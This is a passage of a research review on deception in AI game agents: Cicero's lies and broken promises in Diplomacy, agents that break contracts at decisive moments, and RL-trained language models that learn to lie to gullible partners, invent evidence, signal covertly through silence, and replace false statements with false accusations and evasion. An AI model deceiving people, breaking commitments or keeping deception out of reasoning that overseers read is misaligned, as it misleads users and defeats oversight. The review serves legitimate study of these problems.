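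The new detector flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. With so few, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The single false alarm was a promise to Russia that Germany kept, although it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. A method based on temptation would be expected to make this kind of mistake. Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could extract.

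It is also hard to tell how much the value function contributed, because Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report a version of their network that uses only the wording. The test messages came from the same collection of 12 games as the training messages, so the network may have learned the habits of particular players.

On the much larger set of webDiplomacy games, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of these flags. If people lie in 5% of messages there too, the detector found roughly a fifth of the lies. But the reviewers judged each flag by whether the sender's final orders matched the commitment, so here the test measured whether players kept their promises. The parser used for such comparisons also makes errors. In the study of Cicero's promises, only about half of the broken commitments the parser reported were real.

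Wongkamjan and colleagues want to use the detector to warn players about suspicious proposals, though they have not yet tested the warnings in live games. They write that they aimed for high recall, but a detector that catches a quarter of lies is better suited to giving rare warnings that players can trust. A player who assumed that unflagged proposals were honest would believe most lies.

### What each test requires

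| Test | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Swap the intent and compare messages | A copy of the agent that runs with a chosen intent |
| Compare a message's probability under several intents | The same, plus the model's word probabilities |
| Plan consistency | The plan at the moment of writing |
| Speaker consistency | Messages and moves |
| Causal influence on the listener | A listener that can be run again with other messages, or messages assigned at random |
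| Orders before and after talking | Each player's planned orders before the conversation |
| Promise keeping | Messages and final orders |
| Lie detection with a value function | Messages, the board and a strong model of the game, plus labelled lies for training |

Researchers have no internal records of what human players plan, but they can partly replace them by asking the players. In the studies above, players entered their plans before they talked or labeled their own lies. Both methods depend on players being honest with the researcher.

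Researchers can run an agent that consists of a single language model as often as necessary, but it has no separate intent to swap. They can instead have the model write down its plan before it sends a message, then edit the plan and let the model continue. If the message changes to fit the edited plan, the written plan affects what the model tells others. If the message stays the same, the model may be ignoring its plan when it writes messages, or following a plan other than the one it wrote down.

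## Honesty and broken promises in Cicero's games

The people who played against Cicero in 2022 could not run any of these tests. They saw only its messages and moves, and they did not know it was a program.

Cicero played 40 league games between 19 August and 13 October. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice that of its 82 opponents. Of the 19 players who played at least five games, only one had a higher average.

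The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell players which games included Cicero. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. No message during Cicero's games suggested that anyone had recognised it, although one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game. After the experiment, the team told all the players about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

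### What the claim of honesty rests on

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero reached this level while being "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, in a game where dishonesty is common. The claim rests mainly on Cicero's design, since the dialogue model bases its messages on the move Cicero plans to make, and a filter removes some of the messages that contradict that move.

The expert ratings and the filter test behind the claim come from games other than the 40 league games. The paper does not count lies or broken promises in the league games, though it acknowledges that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans.

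Those earlier tests suggest that between 0.9% and 3.4% of the messages that passed the filter contradicted the plan. If the rate was the same in the league, about 50 to 180 of Cicero's 5,277 messages were false when it sent them. It would still be fair to call the messages "largely honest" overall, though a critic who searched the transcripts would find plenty of lies.

Calling Cicero "helpful" is harder to defend, because it proposes whichever of the other player's plausible moves is best for itself. The other player benefits only when the two players' interests coincide.

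### Promises to England and Russia

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, disputes both the claim that Cicero is honest and a developer's statement that it would "never intentionally backstab". The survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. On this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own.

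The survey sets two conditions for an honest commitment: the speaker must mean it when making it, and must then keep it. These correspond to plan consistency and promise keeping. Its main examples come from transcripts of Cicero's games:

| Cicero's country | What it promised | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| France | To defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea | Told Germany that they were ready to attack |
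| France | To keep a demilitarised zone with England | Soon proposed to Germany that they attack England |
| Austria | Not to attack Russia | Attacked Russia |

The North Sea case is the strongest evidence of a promise that was false from the start. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then offered to defend England there. It later told Germany that England thought it had French support. *AI Deception* calls this premeditated and argues that a change of mind cannot explain the promise, because Cicero made it after planning to break it.

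The order of the messages makes a sincere promise unlikely but does not rule one out. The transcript shows what Cicero wrote but not which moves it was planning, and Cicero recalculated its plan after every message. It could have planned an attack with Germany, switched to helping England during their conversation, and then switched back.

Two reversals in a row would normally be unlikely, but Cicero's set-up made them somewhat more likely because the machine writing to England could be using a plan that did not yet reflect Germany's latest message. The planner also relied on random samples, so two machines might choose different moves when two options were about equally good.

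A simpler explanation is that Cicero was planning the attack all along, and the dialogue model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan. The filter should have stopped such a message, but it missed 7 of the 20 contradictions in its test. A researcher would need to know Cicero's intent when it wrote to England to decide between these explanations.

This evidence doesn't support the claim in *AI Deception* that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that its victim would be undefended. Cicero's planner chose moves and could not plan a series of messages. The closest mechanism was the value filter, which sometimes discarded the draft messages that were worst for Cicero's score. The filter could favour a reassuring message to England, but it evaluated only one message at a time. The survey also doesn't report France's final orders, so its account doesn't show whether Cicero also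 broke the promise.

In a demilitarised zone, both players agree to keep their units out of a region. *AI Deception* presents Cicero's agreement with England as a case of betrayal, but doesn't argue that the agreement was insincere when Cicero made it. The transcript is consistent with Cicero quickly changing its plan. The account again leaves out the players' orders, so it doesn't show whether Cicero followed its proposal to Germany with an attack.

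The attack on Russia is the only one of the three cases in which the survey states that Cicero's move broke the agreement. Its account doesn't show that Cicero was already planning the attack when it agreed to peace. A non-aggression pact also covers later turns, for which Cicero had no plan of its own.

When the Russian player asked Cicero why it had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. This reply is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the dialogue model, not the planner, produces such explanations.

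*AI Deception* reports numerous cases of deception in the transcripts but doesn't give the share of Cicero's promises they represent. The examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often it did so compared with a human player.

### The phone call

In another game, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a bald-faced lie and suggests that it may have increased the other player's trust.

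The statement was certainly false, but it has nothing to do with moves, so neither plan consistency nor promise keeping applies to it. It probably imitates the excuses people give in online games, and it got past the word list meant to block such talk.

No training process rewarded Cicero for claiming to have a girlfriend, so the example is little evidence of whether it learned to lie by trying to win. It does show a drawback of not telling players about the AI, since the other player would not have believed the excuse if they had known Cicero was a program.

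### The designers' answer

The statement about backstabbing came from Mike Lewis, who also worked on the early bargaining agents. He wrote on Twitter that all of Cicero's messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take, but that it sometimes changes its mind. Noam Brown had been more guarded in Popular Science, acknowledging that Cicero still withheld information strategically.

Lewis's explanation fits the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia. It accounts for the North Sea promise only if the plan changed twice, and it does not explain the phone call. It is also too strong as a claim about every message, because Bakhtin and colleagues themselves report that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

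### How sincere messages can lead to a broken promise

The designers and their critics disagree partly because they judge different things. Lewis's claim is about whether Cicero's messages match its plans when it writes them, while a player who has just lost a city judges whether Cicero kept its promise. Cicero replans after every message, so it can break a promise even if every message matched its plan when written.

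Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and has an army in Trieste, next to Venice, where Italy has an army. Attacking Venice has an expected score of 0.20 if the Italian army leaves and 0.12 if it stays and blocks the attack. Holding in Trieste is worth 0.17. Cicero estimates a 60% chance that the Italian army will stay, so attacking is worth about 0.15. It therefore plans to hold, and truthfully tells Italy that it won't attack.

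Italy replies that in that case its army will go west to fight France. Cicero now puts the chance that the army stays at 10%, which raises the value of an attack to about 0.19, about 0.02 more than the value of its current plan. Cicero breaks a promise that people keep 90% of the time if it gains more than 0.0066 by doing so, and it therefore changes its plan and takes Venice.

The only message Cicero sent was true at the time. But Italy's trust made the attack worthwhile, and to Italy the conversation looks like a trap. No rule required Cicero to tell Italy about the new plan, and its filters favoured leaving the plan out of any further message.

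The promise was also evidence of Cicero's plan at the time, but much weaker evidence of its actual move, which Italy needed to know. A promise made early in a turn is generally less reliable than one made just before the deadline, because Cicero can change its plan with each later message.

This also affects how to read "never intentionally backstab". Cicero's planner took as input the conversation in which Cicero had promised not to take Venice, and it chose to attack anyway because the gain was large enough. Most players would call that an intentional backstab, even though no message was a lie.

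### Counting broken promises

*AI Deception* gives examples of deception without saying how often it occurred. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports rates from the 24 games described earlier, in which people played alongside several copies of Cicero. These players knew that a program was taking part. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

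To compare messages with moves, the team had annotators translate 8,878 Diplomacy utterances into *abstract meaning representation*, a formal notation for who does what to whom. About half of the utterances mentioned no move or agreement in the game. The team then trained a parser on these translations to extract moves from new messages. For example, if England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden and Germany agrees, but Germany's final orders send the fleet somewhere else, the program reports a broken commitment.

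| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Reported broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People | People | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

The study concludes that people are more deceptive than Cicero. They were also about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people.

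The program reported about as many broken commitments per game for each Cicero as for each person (1.3 and 1.4), but about half as many per message, because each Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and each person about 107. Only about half of the reports were correct. If the errors are spread evenly over all messages, more of them concern Cicero, and its true number per game is lower than a person's. A rate per promise would be a better measure than a rate per game or per message, since many messages promise nothing.

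The program looks for commitments to particular moves and misses agreements such as "let's be allies", so it would probably miss the pact with Russia. The results therefore cannot show that Cicero was honest about alliances, which matter most over a whole game.

These rates measure promise keeping. The study counts an unannounced change of plan as deception because the other player still relies on the old promise. The rates therefore cannot test Lewis's claim that Cicero's messages matched its current plans. The team logged Cicero's intents during these games, which such a test would need, but used them to measure persuasion.

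Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But their suspicions were hardly better than guesses. People sent each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients caught five of them while marking 162 messages as lies. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

Players may have distrusted Cicero partly because they recognised it. After the first turn, they guessed fairly accurately which players were programs, and their guesses improved during the game. The study counted 5.3% of people's messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. It suggests that they lied to Cicero more because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

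### Agents that punish broken agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, tested whether agents keep more of their agreements when the others punish those who break them. They tried to make breaking an agreement a bad strategy for any agent that expects punishment, whereas Cicero's designers tried to make its messages match its plan.

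Their agents exchange formal contracts about the next turn instead of speaking English, so each contract has a fixed meaning and any player can check whether another has broken it. The team used two types of contract. A *peace contract* forbids two players from attacking each other's units or entering each other's centres. The other type specifies every move that both players will make.

The agents started as no-press players that had learned from human games and then from reward. The team left their policies and value functions unchanged and added a procedure for finding good contracts. It simulates what would happen under a possible contract and compares this with having no agreement. For contracts that specify moves, it looks for a high value of

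(u_i − d_i)(u_j − d_j),

where u_i and u_j are the two players' chances of winning under the contract, and d_i and d_j are their chances without one. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which favours deals that benefit both sides. A deal that raises both players' chances by 3 percentage points scores 9, while one that raises them by 7 and 1 scores only 7, although its total gain is larger.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Peace contracts helped less than contracts that specified exact moves, giving an advantage of up to 56%.

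The team then let some agents break their contracts. A *conditional deviator* signs a contract, assumes that its partner will keep it, and plays whatever move is best for itself. Against agents that always kept their contracts, it won two to three times as often. Cicero chooses its final move in a similar way, except that it does not assume that other players will keep their promises, and it applies a small penalty to moves that depart from its own.

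Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. With the milder one, an agent stops negotiating with anyone who has broken a contract with it. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. With the harsher defence, *sanctioning*, an agent spends the rest of the game trying to maximise

V_i − αV_j,

where V_i is its own chance of winning, V_j is the deviator's, and α is set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 12%. The first scores −5 and the second scores 5. The agent gives up 3 percentage points of its own to take 13 from the deviator.

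Deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents when most players were sanctioning agents. The team then built a deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. To find the thresholds that worked best against six sanctioning agents, the team played more than 40,000 games for each setting.

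| Result for the best deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts specifying moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Reward alone was enough to make the agent keep nearly all its promises once the other players penalized betrayal. But it broke the few remaining contracts late, when doing so could decide the game. Its high win rate after a break does not show how much the break helped, because the agent waited for favourable positions. Since an agent can keep most of its promises and still break one at a decisive moment, the percentage it keeps can be a poor guide to how far to trust it. The same caution applies to Cicero's low rate of broken commitments.

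Sanctioning is also not fully stable. Punishing a deviator lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, so each agent does better if the others do the punishing. The sanctioning agents might also start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues describe their population as only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Cicero's league hid players' names during games, which made it difficult to hold a grudge from one game to the next.

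People could punish Cicero for its betrayals within a game, and probably did, but the threat of punishment gave Cicero little reason to keep its promises because its planner could not foresee that breaking one would hurt it later.

Free-form English would make it harder to punish broken promises, because an agent would have to decide whether "I could help you around Bulgaria" was a promise and whether a later move broke it. If the agent used the parser from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, about half of the players it punished would have broken no commitment.

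## Reinforcement learning on the language model itself

Since Cicero and Kramár's agents, several teams have each trained a single language model to choose actions and write messages, with rewards based on the game's outcome. Cicero's dialogue model never learned from game results, and Kramár's agents exchanged contracts with fixed meanings.

Reinforcement learning on the language model itself treats every word as an action. After a successful game, training makes both the model's sentences and its votes or offers more likely, so the model can learn persuasive messages that no human example contained. The same update can strengthen a lie, a repeated phrase or a private signal. The model also has no equivalent of Cicero's intent, because one network produces both messages and moves and no part of it is labelled as the plan. Researchers can still easily check from the game record whether the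 model kept its promises, but it is harder to check whether its messages matched its plan.

Hidden-role games avoid part of this problem because much of the talk in them is about facts. In Werewolf, a few players are werewolves and know each other, but the villagers don't know who they are. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day everyone talks and then votes to remove a suspect. If a werewolf accuses Bob, a villager, the researcher can tell that the werewolf knows Bob is innocent, because werewolves know who the other werewolves are. Researchers can therefore compare a message with what the speaker knows, even when there is no plan to compare it with.

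### Deal or No Deal without human dialogues

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, went back to the game with books, hats and balls. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and gave it only the rules and its item values. Training repeated three steps up to ten times:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program keeps each player's dialogue if that player scored above the average.
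3. The model trains to imitate the dialogues that remain.

The method is called *filtered behaviour cloning*. Like the algorithm Lewis and colleagues used, it doesn't identify which words led to the points. The training used no KL penalty or human dialogues to keep the model's English from degrading.

The team also varied how closely the players' interests aligned. A player who scores X while the partner scores Y receives a reward of X + λY. If a division gives the two players 10 and 6 points, their rewards are 10 and 6 at λ = 0, 16 each at λ = 1, and 4 and −4 at λ = −1.

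| Game | Partner | Score before training | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (λ = 0) | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Original (λ = 0) | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The model learned to negotiate with people without practising on any, which Lewis's agents had not managed. But it started from a very low level. Untrained GPT-3.5 invented items and submitted offers that did not match. It reached a deal in only 13% of the original games with people, compared with 77% after training. Dividing the scores by these rates gives roughly 6 points per deal before and after training, so the model had mostly learned to finish the game. Liao and colleagues draw the same conclusion, because scores with people no longer rose with training once they left out failed games.

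A model trained to imitate 300 of the human games from Lewis's data set scored 4.8 against people, about the same as with self-play. Two rounds of self-play after this training raised the score to 5.7. In the strictly competitive game (λ = −1), self-play did not help against other players.

The English stayed readable. In the original game the dialogues became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary, while in the cooperative game they became longer, perhaps because the players gained by telling each other everything. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to cooperating with itself, or that better language models may be less prone to the harmful effects of self-play.

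Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for messages that misstated the player's own values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an earlier agreement. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% in the original game. They contrast this with the deception Lewis's team reported, and conclude that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict. But the measure doesn't separate lies from mistakes, so the same drop could come from a model that stopped proposing impossible divisions but started lying occasionally about how much it valued the items.

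### Honest messages and greedy moves

A game with simpler rules makes it easier to see how reward affects honesty. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed Trust-and-Split for this purpose in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their requests.

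The best joint policy is to report hands truthfully and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That player scores 100 points and the other scores 0, an average of 50. If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

The team trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own points. All of them ended up with scores near 27.5. The agents told each other honestly what hands they held, but each then asked for all the coins.

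Being honest probably did not lower the models' reward. When both players always ask for everything, each receives five coins whatever the messages were, so the reward does not favor either lying or honesty. The models' honesty may simply be left over from their earlier training.

The agent learned to lie when its partner could be persuaded, though the same reward produced honest messages with another partner. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. When GPT-OSS held rock and the trained agent held scissors, the agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS accepted, although it could have checked the claim against the rules. The agent's score rose over training while its partner's fell.

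To make cooperation pay, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An *advantage* is how much better things went after an action than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces an action in round *t* according to the agent's own advantage A_t. The new method uses

A_t + βγ B_t Σ γ^(t − k) A_k,

where B_t is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over earlier rounds *k*, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts older rounds. β sets how much the extra term counts.

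Suppose the agent loses 1 point and its partner gains 3 when the agent gives up some coins, and βγ is 0.5. If earlier rounds went well for the agent and the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes the generous move more likely. If they went badly and the sum is −2, the total is −4, so training makes it less likely. The agent learns to cooperate with partners who treat it well and to stop cooperating when they don't, much as Kramár's agents punished broken contracts.

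These are average points per round for agents based on Qwen 2.5:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for own points | Same kind | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for both players' points | Same kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Rewarded for both players' points | Rewarded for own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewarded for own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

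Training an agent to maximize the agents' total reward works only if all the others are trained that way too. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint gain to protect against agents that are not, and a new agent trained against it learned to cooperate. The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, the output became malformed. Training also requires knowing each partner's rewards, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

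### Rewards for speaking and listening

It is hard to tell from a final score which message helped, so Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded messages directly in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played a text version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice and everyone votes on whom to eject. The agents used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained without data from human games.

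After each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. If *q* is the true imposter, the *listening loss* is

−log π(q | everything the crewmate has seen and heard).

A crewmate that gives the imposter a 25% probability has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives 80% has a loss of 0.22. Minimizing this loss trains the model to learn from what others say. The *speaking reward* is the change in the total probability that crewmates assign to the true imposter after a message. If three crewmates assign 30%, 30% and 40% before the message and 60%, 50% and 70% after it, the total rises from 1.0 to 1.8 and the speaker earns 0.8. The imposter's reward is the negative of this change. The speaking reward is similar to Lowe's causal influence measure, except that it is used for training and measures how far beliefs move toward the true imposter.

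With both additions, crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from listening. Crewmates shared their suspicions even without the speaking reward, since this was worth doing once the others could use the information. They still won 51% to 56% of games against imposters trained to beat them.

The speaking reward depends on whether listeners become more suspicious of the right player, so a crewmate can earn it with false evidence. Suppose a crewmate correctly suspects Green but saw nothing. Saying "Green was leaving the room with the body" earns more than "I have a feeling about Green" if the others find it more convincing. Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates made up evidence in this way, and they call the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

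The team needed several safeguards to keep the messages in English. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original, and when they set it too low, every reward-trained model produced random text after a few rounds. The model also chose its moves by writing special action words, and training made these so likely that they appeared in conversation. Training the model to predict its next observation as well mostly fixed this.

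In the most instructive failure, crewmates that all learned together sometimes stopped talking and used silence to recognize each other. Only the imposter, which had not learned this habit, still spoke, so the crewmates voted out whoever said something and won almost every game. The team prevented this by keeping one crewmate frozen, since a convention is much less useful when one teammate never learns it. Lewis and colleagues had frozen the negotiating partner for a similar reason.

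### Choosing a strategy before speaking

Several Werewolf agents limit how much reward can affect their wording by using it to train a choice among options. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a language model proposes candidate actions and a separate policy, trained by reward, picks one. This resembles CHAI's choice among drafts. In seven-player games with six people, who knew which player was the program, the agent won about as often as a human in the same seat.

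Other agents first choose a type of message. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes one that plays a shorter version of Werewolf. Reinforcement learning selects the agent's discussion tactic, and a language model carries it out.

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) uses a method called *latent space policy optimisation*, which derives tactics from the agent's own free-form speeches. A program groups the speeches by strategic content, such as accusing someone, defending a teammate or bluffing. An algorithm from game theory then works out how often to use each group, which is far easier than searching over all possible sentences. The language model is then trained to prefer speeches that fit these frequencies, and the cycle repeats with the new speeches.

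At first the Seer's speeches fell mainly into two groups, those that kept the role secret and those that revealed it and shared what the Seer had learned. After two more rounds, the speeches fell into more groups with finer distinctions. The resulting agents won more often than four earlier agents, both as werewolves and as villagers.

Like Cicero's intent, a cluster exists before the speech and a researcher can swap it for another, but it specifies much less. "Accuse someone" doesn't specify whom to accuse or on what grounds, so a speech can match its cluster and still name the wrong player or cite a vote that never happened. He and Chen's dialogue acts for bargaining had the same limitation.

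*DVM* (2025) instead controls the agent's level of play. Its decision-making component receives a target win rate, for instance to give a beginner a fair opponent. The agent played the village side in 30 games at each setting. Its actual win rate rose with the target but did not match it, and high targets were harder to reach than low ones. Other agents received the target only in their prompts, and their win rates hardly changed. With 30 games, each measured rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so only the general trend is clear. A controllable win rate is also no evidence of controllable dialogue, because an agent could lose on purpose by voting badly while talking as well as before.

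### Can a model learn to talk from wins and losses?

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, in six hidden-role games. The trained model played one seat, in different roles, and fixed language models filled the others. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team sabotages missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Three of the other games showed little or no lasting improvement. Only Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policies, gave fairly good results, with an average of 0.61.

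They conclude that a win or loss is too noisy a signal, because it also depends on luck and the other players' mistakes. For example, a good accusation counts against the model if the model loses the game.

In a 2026 study of social games, He and colleagues cite this result but report the opposite. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also trained on wins and losses from one seat. It had first imitated winning turns by stronger models, which raised its win rate on the three training games from 33% to 57%. Reward training then raised it to 81%. On three games the model had not trained on, the rate rose from 40% to 54%.

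Several differences could explain the disagreement, though neither study varies them one at a time. He's model already played competently when the reward training began, so it had more good behaviour to reinforce. It also played every starting position eight times and learned only from differences between those games, which removes much of the luck of the deal. Finally, He's team tested on 720 fixed positions, while Zhang's Werewolf figures come from the training games themselves, so the peak of 0.88 may partly reflect a lucky batch.

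The choice of teammates mattered less than the first training run suggested. He and colleagues compared a model that learned in one seat, beside frozen teammates, with one that controlled its whole team. Both won about 80% of the time on the training games. On unfamiliar games, the single-seat model won 54% of the time and the whole-team model 47%. But when the researchers trained the single-seat model again from the start, its win rate on the unfamiliar games had fallen to 38% by the same point in training.

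Training is harder to keep stable when one model plays every role. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a model of the same size on Werewolf in this way. One side always wins, so the winners' speeches earn a reward even when everybody talks nonsense. The models repeated the game's instructions and mixed languages. The team first trained the model to imitate expert human play, and had GPT-5 check whether each speech was natural, showed some reasoning and avoided such faults. A speech that failed the check earned nothing, even in a won game. They also stopped training when too many speeches failed. Training broke down without these measures.

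This filter changes what the model learns, whereas Cicero's filters checked messages before people saw them. It is based on how a speech reads, so it doesn't remove fluent lies. With the safeguards, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

The same framework also trained a model on conversations between characters with conflicting goals, with GPT-5 scoring them. In one conversation, a character wants fried chicken tonight, but the friend is trying to eat healthily. The trained model promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues list this as a social skill called "strategic commitment". But the conversation ends before the next day, so whether the model would keep its promise doesn't affect the score.

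### Rewarding one skill at a time

Zhang's team got steadier progress by rewarding narrower skills. In the first set of tasks, the model read part of a game and named the players' hidden teams or roles. Accuracy in Avalon rose from 0.55 to 0.78 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and by 0.06 to 0.11 for three other models. The team calls its Avalon curve for a fifth model, DeepSeek-7B, a placeholder until a stable run is finished, so that curve should not be counted as a result. In Werewolf, the Qwen model's guesses improved most on the third day, when it had more discussion to learn from.

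These tasks involve reading but not persuasion, and being good at reading can even make a player say less. In Avalon, the Assassin, a member of the evil team, can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. A model trained only as the Assassin, with only wins and losses as its training signal, improved steadily. Its messages shrank to short statements of agreement, since talking helped it little and the final guess decided the game. Such messages are fluent and hard to catch in a lie, but they convey almost no information.

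To measure influence, the researchers had other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the trained model's message. The model received a higher reward if the second vote matched its target outcome and if votes had shifted toward that outcome. All five models improved. The first vote provides a baseline, which the persuasion measure in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* lacked, but the vote can be repeated only because the listeners are programs.

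The short version of Werewolf had no such baseline. A werewolf's helper chose a villager as its target and earned a reward if others voted for that villager, so it could score well by picking someone the others already suspected. The werewolves won more often after training, so the helper probably changed some votes, but how often others voted for its target is not enough on its own to show this.

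Zhang and colleagues then combined the rewards in full games, with one model playing a whole side. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for correct beliefs about roles, influence on votes and helpful game events, minus penalties for badly formatted answers and for revealing private information in public. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The trained villagers also played 100 games against werewolves played by each of nine models, and won 72% to 96% of them, depending on the model.

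The win rate is only partly a separate test, because the helpful events include voting out a werewolf, which is how villagers win. The paper treats it as separate because winning itself was not rewarded. The opponents were fixed during these games and all the villagers were copies of one model, so the results don't show how the villagers would do with unfamiliar teammates, with people, or against werewolves that adapt to them.

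### Fewer false statements, more false accusations

Reward can change the form of deception without reducing it. He's team had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label speeches by players on the hidden side, and kept a label only if it came with an exact quotation:

| Share of hidden players' speeches | After imitation | After 180 reward updates | After 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State something the speaker knows is false | 13% | 8% | 7% |
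| Cast suspicion on someone the speaker knows is innocent | 22% | 34% | 40% |

A false statement about who voted for whom is risky because everyone can look it up, but no one can refute a remark like "Bob has been very quiet". A lie detector that compared claims with the record would have rated this model as more honest after training.

The same shift appeared in a test outside the games, where the model acts as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. Between the end of imitation training and the last update, outright false answers fell from 47% to 31%, while evasive or partly concealing answers rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers did not clearly change. Cicero's filters also favoured omission over lying, but they were designed to, whereas nobody designed this training to have that effect.

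The hidden side's deception seems to have been specific to its training opponent, Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma, but was 37.5% both before and after training against a model not used in training. The majority side's gains carried over much better to new opponents, probably because sharing information and voting together helps against any opponent.

### Written reasoning as a stated plan

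A language model can supply the missing plan by writing one before it speaks. Zhang's agents do something similar. At certain points they record which players they suspect, and for each public message they record its intended effect, such as getting others to vote for Bob.

Writing such notes affects how models play even without training. When the team asked untrained models to write both kinds of note, the villagers' win rate rose for all five models, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, though the smaller gains could be chance. When the models wrote only the note about the intended effect, the villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12% for one model, perhaps because it was better at turning people against the wrong player. These results don't establish that a particular message follows from a particular note.

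The reward also affects what the model writes in its notes. The model earns points when its recorded suspicions are correct, which encourages it to record its best guess. It also earns points when the group moves in the recorded direction, which encourages it to record aims that are easy to achieve. A note such as "get them to vote for Bob" might therefore be a forecast of the vote rather than a plan to influence it.

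Raters in Zhang's study considered whether speeches and votes agreed with the private notes, but only as part of broader scores for strategy and coordination. The paper doesn't report separately how often a message matched its note. The broader scores rose after training, with strategy going from 1.2 to 2.4 out of 5. The paper describes the raters as human but also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opponent models, so a language model probably gave many of the ratings.

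Free-form reasoning has a different weakness, which is that its language can drift during training, as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* reports in frontier models. Rewarding the reasoning for looking acceptable could make the problem worse, because a model that deceives and leaves the deception out of its notes would score better than one that writes it down. The reasoning must also come before the messages to guide them, unlike the summary in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which is written after the negotiation.

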